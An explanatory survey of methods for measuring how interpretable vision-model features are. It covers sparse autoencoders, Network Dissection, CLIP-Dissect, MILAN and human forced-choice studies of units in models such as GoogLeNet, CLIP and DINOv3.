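# Measuring how interpretable the features of large vision models are

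## What a feature is and what an interpretability score claims

A vision foundation model is a general-purpose image network. Its developers train it once on a very large collection of pictures, and other people reuse it for many jobs, such as sorting photographs, outlining objects, or feeding pictures to a chatbot or a robot. The network turns each picture into many thousands of numbers. Some of these go up when the picture contains something a person would recognise, such as fur or the rim of a wheel, while others follow no pattern anyone has been able to describe. Research on feature interpretability tries to measure how far people can understand such numbers, and usually reports a score for a single feature or an average over a whole model.

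Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, gave a general reason for wanting interpretability. Nobody can list every way a system might fail at a complex task, so testing leaves gaps, and explanations are one way to make them visible. They add that many systems need no explanation, because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works. Vision foundation models fit neither exception very well. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, note that clinics and makers of self-driving cars increasingly use them.

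### From a picture to a unit

Most of the leading models are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted this design from language models with as few changes as possible. The smallest model in that paper, ViT-Base, cuts a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels square. A patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The model multiplies these by a matrix of learned weights to get a vector of 768 numbers (the two counts happen to match in ViT-Base), then adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, which ends up as a summary of the whole picture.

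The 197 vectors then pass through 12 layers. Each layer starts with an attention step, where every vector takes in a weighted mix of information from all the others. The vector for a patch of yellow kernels can then reflect the leaves around it. Next, a small two-layer network processes each vector separately, expanding it from 768 numbers to 3,072 and shrinking it back. Both steps add their result to the existing vector.

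Each of these numbers is an activation. A unit is one position in the list, such as number 412 of the 768 after the last layer, followed across all patches and pictures. A unit has one value per patch, so it gives a coarse 14 × 14 map for each picture. Researchers take the maximum or the average over the patches when they want one value per picture. Older convolutional networks, which dominate the early research, instead slide small learned filters across the image. The output of one filter over all locations is a channel, which also counts as a unit.

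A unit need not be a single position. Fix any list of 768 weights *w*, multiply it entry by entry with the activation vector *h*, and add up the products:

$$w \cdot h = \sum_i w_i h_i$$

The result measures how far the activation points in the direction *w*. A single neuron is the case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

### Showing a unit to a person

People can't interpret a list of activations, so researchers use images to show what a unit responds to. The simplest way is to run the model over a large dataset, sort the images by the unit's activation and show the top few. Colin and colleagues show the top nine.

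Nine photographs of tractors in cornfields don't show whether the unit responds to tractors, corn or ploughed soil. Heatmaps are meant to show which it is. RISE, the method used in Colin and colleagues' study, hides random parts of an image many times, records the activation each time, and gives high values to regions that tend to be visible when the activation is strong. The resulting map is an estimate, and other methods may produce a different one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that attribution methods, which include heatmaps, can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some turned out to be insensitive to the model's parameters.

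Feature visualization generates an image instead of using photographs. The computer starts from an arbitrary image, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation, changes the pixels to increase it, and repeats. The blog post *Playing with Vision Embeddings* (Jensen, 2026) applies this procedure to a small version of the model DINOv3, adjusting the image to match the model's whole output to a chosen direction. One direction produces corn kernels, another produces a triumphal arch, and their sum produces an image that Jensen labels "Kernel Arch". However, Colin and colleagues warned their participants that feature visualizations "can look a little bizarre or unnatural".

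### Why one neuron is often not one feature

People who looked at the images that most strongly activate individual neurons repeatedly found that a single neuron responded to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons, with features sharing neurons.

Suppose, for example, that a layer has two neurons and stores three features. The direction for wheels is (1, 0), the direction for fur is (0, 1), and the direction for corn is (0.6, 0.8). A wheel feature of strength 5 produces the activations (5, 0), and a corn feature of strength 5 produces (3, 4). The first neuron is therefore active for both wheels and corn, and the second for both fur and corn. Anyone who judged this layer one neuron at a time would call it muddled, even though the three features have distinct directions.

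A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. In the notation of Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, it turns the activation vector *e* of one patch into a code *z* and then rebuilds the vector from the code:

$$z = \sigma\left(W_{enc}(e - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\right), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{dec}\, z + b_{pre}$$

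The two *b* terms are offsets and can be zero here. The encoder *W_enc* has one row of weights for each feature. If the rows are the three directions above and the input is the corn patch (3, 4), wheels score 3, fur scores 4, and corn scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. In the common TopK version, the sparsity rule σ then keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so with K = 1 the code is (0, 0, 5). The decoder multiplies each remaining value by its feature's direction, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back (3, 4).

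Real activations usually can't be reconstructed exactly. A patch with activation (3.2, 3.9) gets a corn value of 5.04 and is reconstructed as roughly (3.02, 4.03), a squared error of about 0.05. Training adjusts the weights over many patches to reduce this error while keeping the sparsity rule in force. It uses no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards whether the third feature represents corn.

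In the toy example, a patch that contains a wheel of strength 3 and fur of strength 4 also produces (3, 4), and the SAE will wrongly output corn. The method is based on the assumption that only a few features are active at once, and when that assumption fails, it can output a feature that is absent. Layers with hundreds of dimensions have far more room for nearly perpendicular directions, so exact collisions like this one should be rare, but the assumption is still needed. Colin and colleagues used K = 38 with a dictionary of 7,680 features for a layer of 768 dimensions, so about one in two hundred features may be active on a given patch.

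Researchers still disagree about how well this works. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis. They report that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, and that an SAE can find sensible-looking features where there is no superposition to undo. Chiaburu and colleagues list studies that found SAE features easier to understand than neurons, and others that found SAE features fragile and unstable. They also argue, seemingly correctly, that SAE designers can get the sparse, nearly perpendicular dictionary they optimise for without any of its directions matching something a human would recognise.

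### Which models

Colin and colleagues' comparison covers two supervised vision transformers and four foundation models. The supervised ones learned from photographs with human labels. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match a whole image with its caption, and *PoseBench* (2026) puts its training data at hundreds of millions of image-text pairs from the web. Google's SigLIP also learned from images and captions, but it was trained to classify each possible pairing separately as a match or a mismatch. Meta's DINOv2 was trained without text. A student network learned to reproduce a teacher network's output across different crops of the same image, using 142 million curated images according to *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026). Its successor, DINOv3, was trained on LVD-1689M, a set of about 1.7 billion images, according to *Generalizable AI-Generated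 Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026). Meta's *Introducing DINOv3* presents it as the first model trained without human labels or captions to beat caption-trained models across a broad range of tests.

Of the models on that list, DINOv3 is current as of late 2026, while CLIP, DINOv2 and the first SigLIP are older models that people still use. *RADIO1D* (2026) picks out two popular specialists: SigLIP 2, which supplies the visual input of chatbots such as Qwen3-VL, and DINOv3, which does best on tasks that need an answer for every part of the image, such as outlining objects. In *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) chose these two and the segmentation model SAM 3 as teachers for a combined model.

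Size is the bigger mismatch. ViT-Base has 86 million parameters, and five of the six models in the interpretability comparison are about that size. *Clipstral* (Csákány, 2026) introduced an image-text encoder with 1.2 billion parameters and compared it with 13 open encoders of up to 4 billion. Meta has released one with 30 billion, about 350 times as many as ViT-Base. Colin and colleagues found that the foundation models they tested scored below a supervised model of the same size, and they say nobody knows whether this holds for larger models.

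The usual rankings of vision models don't measure interpretability, because a model could rank first with features that no human can make sense of. For example, in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) attached 70 vision encoders to three language models and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks, including tests of question answering, reading text in images and captioning.

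### What "interpretable" can mean

If a study reports that a model's corn feature is highly interpretable, it may mean that people who have looked at the display can predict whether, or where, the feature will be active in a picture they have not seen. Colin and colleagues call the ability to predict where "localizability", and they test it by asking people to click on a new image.

"Interpretable" may also mean that people can name the feature. This is called semanticity, and the test is to have people write a short description of the feature. People may be able to predict where a feature will appear without being able to describe it, or find it easy to name but hard to point to.

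Neither ability shows how the feature affects the network's output. Suppose a classifier decides whether a photograph shows a tractor. People may find the corn in every picture and call it corn without knowing whether the feature raises the tractor score, lowers it or has no effect on it. To find out, someone has to intervene by suppressing or strengthening the feature inside the network and observing the output. Barez and colleagues define a feature as one whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, and they warn that many SAE features may fail the second condition. By that standard, a good share of what vision papers call features are only candidate features.

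Gradient × input estimates the effect with less compute by multiplying the slope of the output with respect to the feature by the feature's activation. In the toy layer, suppose a classifier computes a "farm" score as half the first neuron plus the whole of the second. The corn patch (3, 4) scores 0.5 × 3 + 4 = 5.5. The slope along the corn direction is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.1, and multiplying it by the feature's activation of 5 gives 5.5, so the corn feature accounts for the entire score. The estimate is exact because the classifier is linear. With more layers between the feature and the output, the slope holds only for small changes.

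Colin and colleagues used this estimate to pick the features to test, three for each of 559 images. They asked participants where a feature was or what it was, but not what it did. The scores therefore cover features that matter for classification, but they do not show that people understand how those features contribute to it.

A person could understand every feature in the dictionary and still be unable to say why the model gave a particular picture its label. Doshi-Velez and Kim separate global interpretability, which means knowing what patterns are present in general, from local interpretability, which means knowing the reasons for a particular decision. Feature scores concern the global kind. With 38 active features on each of 196 patches, one photograph can involve 7,448 feature values, and explaining why the model answered "mud turtle" requires identifying which of them contributed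 and how much. It also requires accounting for what the SAE fails to reconstruct, which was between a tenth and three tenths of the variance in Colin and colleagues' models.

### Three levels of evidence

The evidence for any of these claims also varies in how close it comes to real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task or a shortened version of it. If the explanation is for doctors, researchers have doctors make diagnoses with it and check whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the results compared with a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other humans help with the same task. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they test the system directly on its intended purpose.

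Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or predict a model's output from an explanation and an input. They might also see the output and say what change to the input would alter it. Clicking where a feature should be active is also a human-grounded task, but participants predict the behavior of one unit instead of the whole model. Asking what would change the output comes closest to testing whether people know what a feature does.

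Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula, such as a count of how many features are active at once, instead of experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it appropriate when such experiments have already validated the measure, or when the method is too immature to justify them. Chiaburu and colleagues observe that researchers very often judge vision SAEs by reconstruction error or dictionary structure alone, without a user study.

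Doshi-Velez and Kim say that a claim about interpretability should match the type of evaluation used to support it. If lay people can click on the right part of an ImageNet photograph, that is good evidence about lay people and photographs of that kind. Finding out whether a radiologist could use the same model's features to catch a missed tumour would require a study with radiologists.

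## Comparing features with images that people have labelled

Researchers can score a unit without running a new experiment by comparing its activations with images in which people have already marked what is where. People need to label the images only once, and a computer can then score every unit in a network. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built such a score in *Network Dissection*, which Colin and colleagues believe was the first framework for comparing the interpretability of different vision models.

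### How Network Dissection scores a unit

The labels come from Broden, a collection that Bau and colleagues put together from five existing datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

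To score a unit, the computer runs the network on every Broden image and records the unit's activation at every position. It then sets a threshold that only 0.5% of those activations exceed. Activation maps are coarser than images, so it enlarges each map to the size of the labels by interpolation and treats every pixel above the threshold as active. That gives an active region *M* and, for each concept, a labelled region *L*. The score is their intersection over union (IoU):

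$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

Both counts cover the whole dataset except images that have no labels in the concept's category. The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest IoU, and it counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector, so twenty dog detectors add only one to the score.

Suppose the images contain a million pixels, so the unit is active on 5,000 of them. If annotators marked 8,000 pixels as corn and 1,500 of those are active, the union has 5,000 + 8,000 − 1,500 = 11,500 pixels, and the IoU is 1,500 / 11,500, or about 0.13. That is well above the threshold, even though 70% of the unit's active pixels aren't corn. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show example units from the network ResNet-152 with IoUs between 0.087 and 0.293.

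The cut-off of 0.04 is low. A concept exactly as large as the active region passes with an overlap of only 8%, so passing is weak evidence about a single unit. The cut-off seems defensible for comparing networks, because Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the order of the networks.

The fixed threshold also limits how high a unit can score on common concepts. Every pixel in Broden is labelled with one of eleven colour names. If black covered 15% of the pixels, a unit active only on black pixels could score at most 0.5 / 15 = 0.033, and would fail.

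Bau and colleagues checked the names against human judgment by showing raters 15 images with the active patches highlighted and asking whether a phrase described most of the patches. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of names that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only units for which raters had already accepted a human description (194 of 256 in the last layer), so they leave out the hardest cases. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) breaks the results down by type of concept. For texture units in the last layer, raters accepted 39% of the automatic names and 96% of the human ones.

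### Which networks came out ahead

All the networks in the 2017 comparison were convolutional. ResNet had the most distinct detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more distinct detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. Self-supervised networks, which learn without human labels, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. One self-supervised network, trained to add colour to grey pictures, had almost no colour detectors.

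The ranking depends on how detectors are counted. VGG came first when Zhou and colleagues divided the number of distinct detectors by the number of units in the layer. Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768 and found many more detectors at nearly the same accuracy. A wider layer has more units that could match a label, so ResNet's lead may be partly due to its width.

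These rankings are out of date. The self-supervised networks were mostly variants of AlexNet trained on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles, so their shortage of object detectors is only weak evidence that DINOv3 would have few.

### Are single neurons special directions?

The result of the rotation experiment has held up better. Earlier researchers had reported that a random mixture of neurons was as easy to interpret as a single neuron. If so, there would be little point in naming individual neurons, since almost any direction in activation space would be as easy to interpret.

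Bau and colleagues took the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and multiplied their activations by a random rotation matrix. Each new unit was a weighted mixture of all the old ones. If a layer had just two units, one for wheels and one for fur, a 45-degree rotation would give one unit that adds wheel and fur and another that subtracts one from the other. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can reverse it.

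The rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct detectors, and smaller rotations reduced the number less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks and found a drop in both. They also retrained the upper layers on rotated and unrotated activations, which gave accuracies of 51.7% and 51.9%. A network can therefore lose most of its nameable units and still classify about as well as before.

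This shows that neurons match labels better than random directions do, but not that neurons are the best directions available. In the toy layer of the previous section, the corn direction lay between two neurons, so a method that scores only neurons would miss it.

Zhou and colleagues also found a mixture in the rotated layer that detected heads. Its top-activating images were very consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single neuron. Someone who looked only at the top images could have wrongly preferred the mixture.

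### Combining labels

Some units respond to things that take several labels to describe. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) therefore scores logical formulas as well as single labels. OR merges two labelled regions, AND keeps the pixels that have both labels, and NOT keeps the pixels that lack a label. Suppose that in the corn example annotators also marked 2,000 pixels as wheat, and 1,200 of these are active. The overlap for "corn OR wheat" is 2,700 pixels and the union is 12,300, so the IoU rises from 0.13 for "corn" alone to 0.22.

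There are too many formulas to try them all, so the search keeps the ten best, extends each with one more concept, scores the results and again keeps the best ten. Mu and Andreas applied it to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The average IoU was 0.059 with single labels and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. One unit was labelled "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-part formula raised the IoU to 0.17 and showed that the unit responded to sports fields in general, except football fields.

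Allowing longer formulas can hardly lower the best score, since the shorter ones remain available, and a long enough chain of ORs will raise the IoU whether or not the things a unit responds to are related. So the improvement doesn't mean that the units make sense. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

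Later work has improved parts of the procedure. Keeping only ten formulas at each step can miss the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search that always finds it, partly by discarding formulas that cannot be the best. Earlier methods also use a threshold that limits them to explaining each unit's highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides each unit's activations into several ranges and searches for a separate formula for each range.

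### Names without pixel labels

Pixel labels are expensive to make. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoided them by using CLIP, which can estimate how well any word fits any image. They took a set of unlabelled images and the 20,000 most common English words, and calculated the fit of every word to every image. They then recorded the unit's average activation on each image and picked the word that best matched the pattern. In its simpler form, the score for a word *t* is

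$$\text{score}(t) = \log p(t \mid B) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

Here *B* is the set of images that activate the unit most, and *p(t | B)* is the product of CLIP's probabilities for the word over those images. The term *p(t)* is the average of the same product over all units in the layer, and λ sets the weight of *p(t)*.

With two images and λ = 1, if CLIP gives "corn" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, their product is 0.2. If the layer average for "corn" is 0.01, the score is log 20, about 3.0. "Plant" may fit both images better, at 0.6 each, for a product of 0.36, but if its layer average is 0.09, it scores only log 4, about 1.4. "Corn" scores higher because "plant" would suit many other units too. Oikarinen and Weng's final version uses the top 100 images and gives lower-ranked ones slightly less weight.

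Oikarinen and Weng also used the CLIP-Dissect score to judge whether a unit is interpretable. Two evaluators looked at the ten top-activating images of each of 500 random units and rated the unit's name as fitting (1), partly fitting (0.5) or not fitting (0). The ratings averaged 0.655. Oikarinen and Weng then set a cut-off score of 0.16, the lowest at which the units above it had an average rating of at least 0.75. By that standard, 69.7% of the units in one network and 77.8% in another were interpretable. In a larger study, crowd workers gave the names an average rating of 3.57 out of 5. Names drawn at random from the vocabulary still averaged 2.61, which narrows the useful range of the scale.

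*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which generates a phrase for a unit instead of picking a word from a list. Its developers showed people the 15 top-activating images of a unit with the active regions marked, and asked what the regions had in common. They collected answers for 20,000 units from seven networks, with three people per unit. A captioning model trained on the answers estimates how likely a person is to use a phrase for a given unit's regions, and a language model estimates how likely the phrase is regardless of the unit. MILAN combines the two estimates in the formula above, with λ = 0.2.

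To evaluate the phrases selected by that score, MILAN's developers compared them with descriptions people had written, using a text-similarity measure called BERTScore. Across four networks, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38, Network Dissection 0.21 to 0.25, and compositional explanations 0.01 to 0.03. The compositional formulas, which had done so well on IoU, were the least similar to the human descriptions. MILAN's developers attribute this partly to the formulas' complexity and partly to a smaller vocabulary.

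MILAN's phrases can also be badly wrong. It gave the label "noodle dishes" to a unit that people had linked to food, instruments, and yellow and green animals, and "athletes" to a unit for crowds. Still, its developers used the names to improve a classifier. They trained it on photographs, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner, then tested it on photographs with random names, where its accuracy was 58.8%. Removing 13 units whose descriptions mentioned text raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while removing units without regard to their descriptions raised it by less than one point. This is evidence that the names had identified something that affected the classifier's output. An overlap score alone can't provide such evidence.

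### Change the images and the name changes

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared IoU with other metrics and found that it performed well, so the bigger worry is the data used to calculate it.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran Network Dissection twice on the same ResNet-18, once with the ADE20k images and once with the Pascal images. Both sets are parts of Broden. In the final layer before the output, 123 neurons passed the 0.04 cut-off on both sets, and about half of them got very different names (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix). These are some of them:

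| Neuron | Name from ADE20k | Name from Pascal | IoU on ADE20k | IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | pool table | tv | 0.193 | 0.086 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether these neurons are polysemantic, with each dataset revealing one of their meanings. Only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the cut-off for both names.

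The threshold probably contributes to this. It marks the top 0.5% of each unit's activations in the chosen dataset, so every unit gets an active region, even if nothing in the dataset activates it strongly. The datasets also differ considerably in content. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal on a bed.

Directions learned from labels are just as unstable. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each of 32 concepts on each of the two datasets and compared the resulting directions in activation space. The classifiers recognised their concepts well, but the average cosine similarity between the two directions for the same concept was 0.078, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

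They advise choosing labelled images that resemble the network's training images. For a model trained on more than a billion web pictures, it is hard to see which labelled dataset would qualify. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) partly solves this problem by using segmentation models, which outline any concept the user types in, to produce the masks that annotators used to draw. The results are comparable to those of earlier methods on datasets with human labels, and the framework also works on datasets without any. Researchers can therefore pick images closer to the training data, but they depend on the segmentation model to draw the outlines correctly.

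### Matching a label and making sense

Colin and colleagues object that Network Dissection treats agreement with a concept as if it were interpretability. A feature can have either one without the other.

A unit can detect something clear that the dataset has no label for. Mu and Andreas found a unit whose best short formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These objects all have visible vertical rails, but Broden has no label for vertical rails. When a label is missing, the IoU for the right concept is effectively zero, so the unit either fails or passes under a wrong name. Bau and colleagues acknowledged this limit from the start. CLIP-Dissect's vocabulary of 20,000 words doesn't fully solve the problem, because the method can still name a unit after things that usually show a pattern rather than the pattern itself. It named a unit that probably detects stripes "zebra", and one that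 probably detects blue "underwater".

Conversely, a unit can match a label that still misleads people who rely on it. The "bullring" unit passed the cut-off, and a unit that is active on several unrelated things can also pass if one of them has a label. Even a good name may describe only the images that activate a unit most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng sampled images further down the ranking and found that their names suited the top 0.1% quite well but were often only loosely related to images from the top 1% and 5%.

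Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested what people can do with the labels. They gave 100 participants weighted lists of concepts as explanations of a classifier's decisions, and showed another 25 only example images. Participants recognised 72% of the concepts in a picture when the list had 8 entries and 57% when it had 32. With the 8-concept lists, they predicted the classifier's output correctly 65% of the time, compared with 60% for the group with example images. The spread among participants was several times larger than that difference.

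## Asking people which of two images activates a unit

A label can match a unit without helping anyone predict what the unit will do. Researchers can test prediction without labels by showing people examples of what activates a unit and then asking about images they haven't seen. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) designed such a test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They wanted to know whether feature visualizations help people understand a unit, and they included ordinary photographs only as a baseline. Later studies used the test to compare whole models.

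### One trial

The participant sees twenty images. Nine reference images on one side activate the unit very strongly, and nine on the other side activate it very weakly or negatively. Two new photographs in the middle, the query images, come from the top and bottom ends of the unit's activations. The participant picks the one that should activate the unit strongly by clicking 1, 2 or 3 next to it, depending on how confident they are. The screen then shows the right answer. Someone who guesses at random will be right half the time.

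For a unit that responds to corn, the strong examples might be nine photographs of cobs and kernels, the weak examples nine photographs of cars, and the queries a plate of sweetcorn and a bus. Participants don't have to name the feature or know what a neural network is. Borowski and colleagues told lay participants that the strong examples were the "favorite images" of a computer program, and asked which query would be another favorite.

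The researchers made the task as easy as they could. For each unit, they ran GoogLeNet on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and took the reference and query images from those that activated the unit most and least. The scores therefore approximate an upper limit on how much the examples can help.

### Photographs beat synthetic images

In the first experiment, ten people who knew convolutional networks judged 45 units from nine layers. They did the task with photographs as references, with feature visualizations as references, and with no references. Without references they scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing. With feature visualizations they scored well above chance, but they scored higher with photographs and, on the trials they got right, answered 3.7 seconds faster.

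A second experiment with 23 people varied the number of examples. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, later repeated the main comparison online with 260 crowd workers. Photographs won every time:

| Experiment | Examples of the unit | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with feature visualizations |
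|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory experiment | 9 strong, 9 weak | 92% | 82% |
| Second laboratory experiment | 9 strong, 9 weak | 91% | 72% |
| Second laboratory experiment | 1 strong | 73% | 64% |
| Online replication | 9 strong, 9 weak | 84% | 65% |

Lay participants did about as well as experts, so later studies could use crowd workers. Borowski and colleagues also tested whether published feature visualizations look convincing only because researchers pick the best ones. Units chosen for their clear visualizations were at most slightly easier for participants than randomly chosen units.

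Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the queries were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that natural images are the right test because people want to understand how units behave on them. That seems a good reason to prefer photographs when explaining a unit to someone. But correct choices don't show that the participants had worked out which part of the photographs mattered, because they can match two similar scenes without knowing that.

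### Covering part of a photograph

The main part of the 2021 study addressed this problem. Supporters of feature visualization had argued that a synthetic image isolates what causes a unit to activate, while a photograph also contains things that merely tend to appear alongside the cause. If so, people who have seen the synthetic images should be better at predicting how covering part of a picture changes the unit's activation.

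Zimmermann and colleagues took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of it with a plain square whose sides were 40% as long as the image's. They tried every possible position and kept two versions, one where the square lowered the activation most and one where the activation stayed highest. Participants saw both versions and were asked to pick the one that activates the unit more. For a unit that responds to corn, the right answer would be the version in which the corn is still visible.

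The experiment covered 18 units of GoogLeNet and used five groups of 50 crowd workers. One group saw nine feature visualizations, another saw nine photographs, and a third saw a mixture of both. The fourth saw photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, and the fifth saw no examples.

The group without examples scored 60%, and the other four scored between 66% and 67%. Those four didn't differ significantly from one another, so the test didn't show the claimed advantage of synthetic images. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the workers' scores.

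Reaching even the 60% requires no knowledge of the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that always choosing the version with less contrast under the square would score 63%. Choosing the version where the main object was more visible also gave about 63%. The examples therefore raised scores only three or four points above what a simple rule achieves.

Photographs lost their lead in this task as well. Both queries are copies of the same photograph, so recognising its general subject doesn't help, which is probably why the lead disappeared. This suggests that some of the 92% in the original task came from matching whole scenes, although the two tasks differ in other ways. For example, a large square can't cover a small feature precisely, and the two squares may overlap. Participants tended to do better when the two versions differed more in activation, so the low score is partly due to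 the difficulty of the trials.

### Nine models and 130,000 answers

Averaging the forced-choice scores of many units gives a score for a model. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used these averages to test whether larger models and larger training sets had made units easier to understand. One reason to expect this was that a larger model has more units, so fewer features might have to share a unit. Another was that earlier research had found that models trained on more data make decisions more like those of humans.

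The smallest of their nine models was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network with 89 million. ResNet-50, a wider version of ResNet-50, and DenseNet-201 differed in width and depth, and ViT-B was a vision transformer. To study the effect of training data, they included a ResNet and a transformer trained with CLIP's method on 400 million examples, compared with about one million for the ImageNet versions. The ninth model was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that fool a network. Other researchers had reported that such training improves feature visualizations.

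The team drew 84 units from each model, choosing a random layer and then a random unit in it, so that wide layers would not dominate the sample. Thirty people judged each unit. Each crowd worker did some practice trials, then 40 real trials mixed with five "catch" trials that had an obvious answer. The team discarded the work of anyone who missed more than one catch trial, took less than 135 seconds, clicked the same position on the screen more than 90% of the time, or failed other checks.

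More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 responses passed the checks. Of the rejected responses, 10,570 failed only because the worker had already taken part. The team published all the responses as the ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI) dataset, along with the images, confidence ratings and reaction times.

With photographs as references, people chose correctly around 80% of the time for all nine models, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old at the time, and people did worse on ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B. The models' ImageNet classification accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% and had no visible relation to their interpretability scores.

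Feature visualizations again helped less than photographs in every model where the two were compared. The comparison excluded the two transformers because there was no accepted way to make visualizations for them. Visualizations of the attack-resistant ResNet-50 helped clearly more than those of the ordinary one, but still much less than photographs.

Zimmermann and colleagues found no gain from scale, but they could have missed a small one. They chose the number of units to detect a difference of ten percentage points between two models, the smallest they considered relevant in practice. Their largest model is also much smaller than current image encoders with billions of parameters. They thought larger models were unlikely to change the result, but this is an extrapolation. The study also tested only individual units, so it would miss interpretable features spread across many neurons.

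Scores varied much more between individual units than between models. In the two CLIP-style models, units in later layers tended to be easier, but most of the other models showed no such trend. Each unit's score is quite noisy. If people's true accuracy on a unit is 80%, thirty independent answers give a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The dataset is therefore better suited to comparing groups of units than to deciding which of two similar units is clearer.

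Getting more precise scores, or covering more units, quickly becomes expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Their study cost about $12,000 and covered roughly a tenth as many units. At the same rate as GoogLeNet, testing a sparse autoencoder for a single layer would cost slightly more if it had 7,680 features, the size Colin and colleagues used for most of their models. Because of costs like these, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the raters with an image-similarity model in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

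### When the images are less extreme

For all the scores so far, the strong query came from the very top of a unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and its CLIP-style counterpart with both queries less extreme. They took the strong query from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, then the 95th, then the 85th. They kept the reference images the same.

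Accuracy fell sharply at the first step, from the most extreme images to those around the 99th percentile of activation. With feature visualizations, which the team tested in fewer of the harder versions, it dropped almost to chance. The step is small in activation rank but skips many images. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million photographs, so roughly 12,800 of them activate a unit more strongly than its 99th percentile.

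Scores fell for nearly all units on the harder version, but the size of the drop had little to do with a unit's score on the easy version. Selecting the units with the highest easy-version scores would therefore pick out some that people understand only at the extremes of activation.

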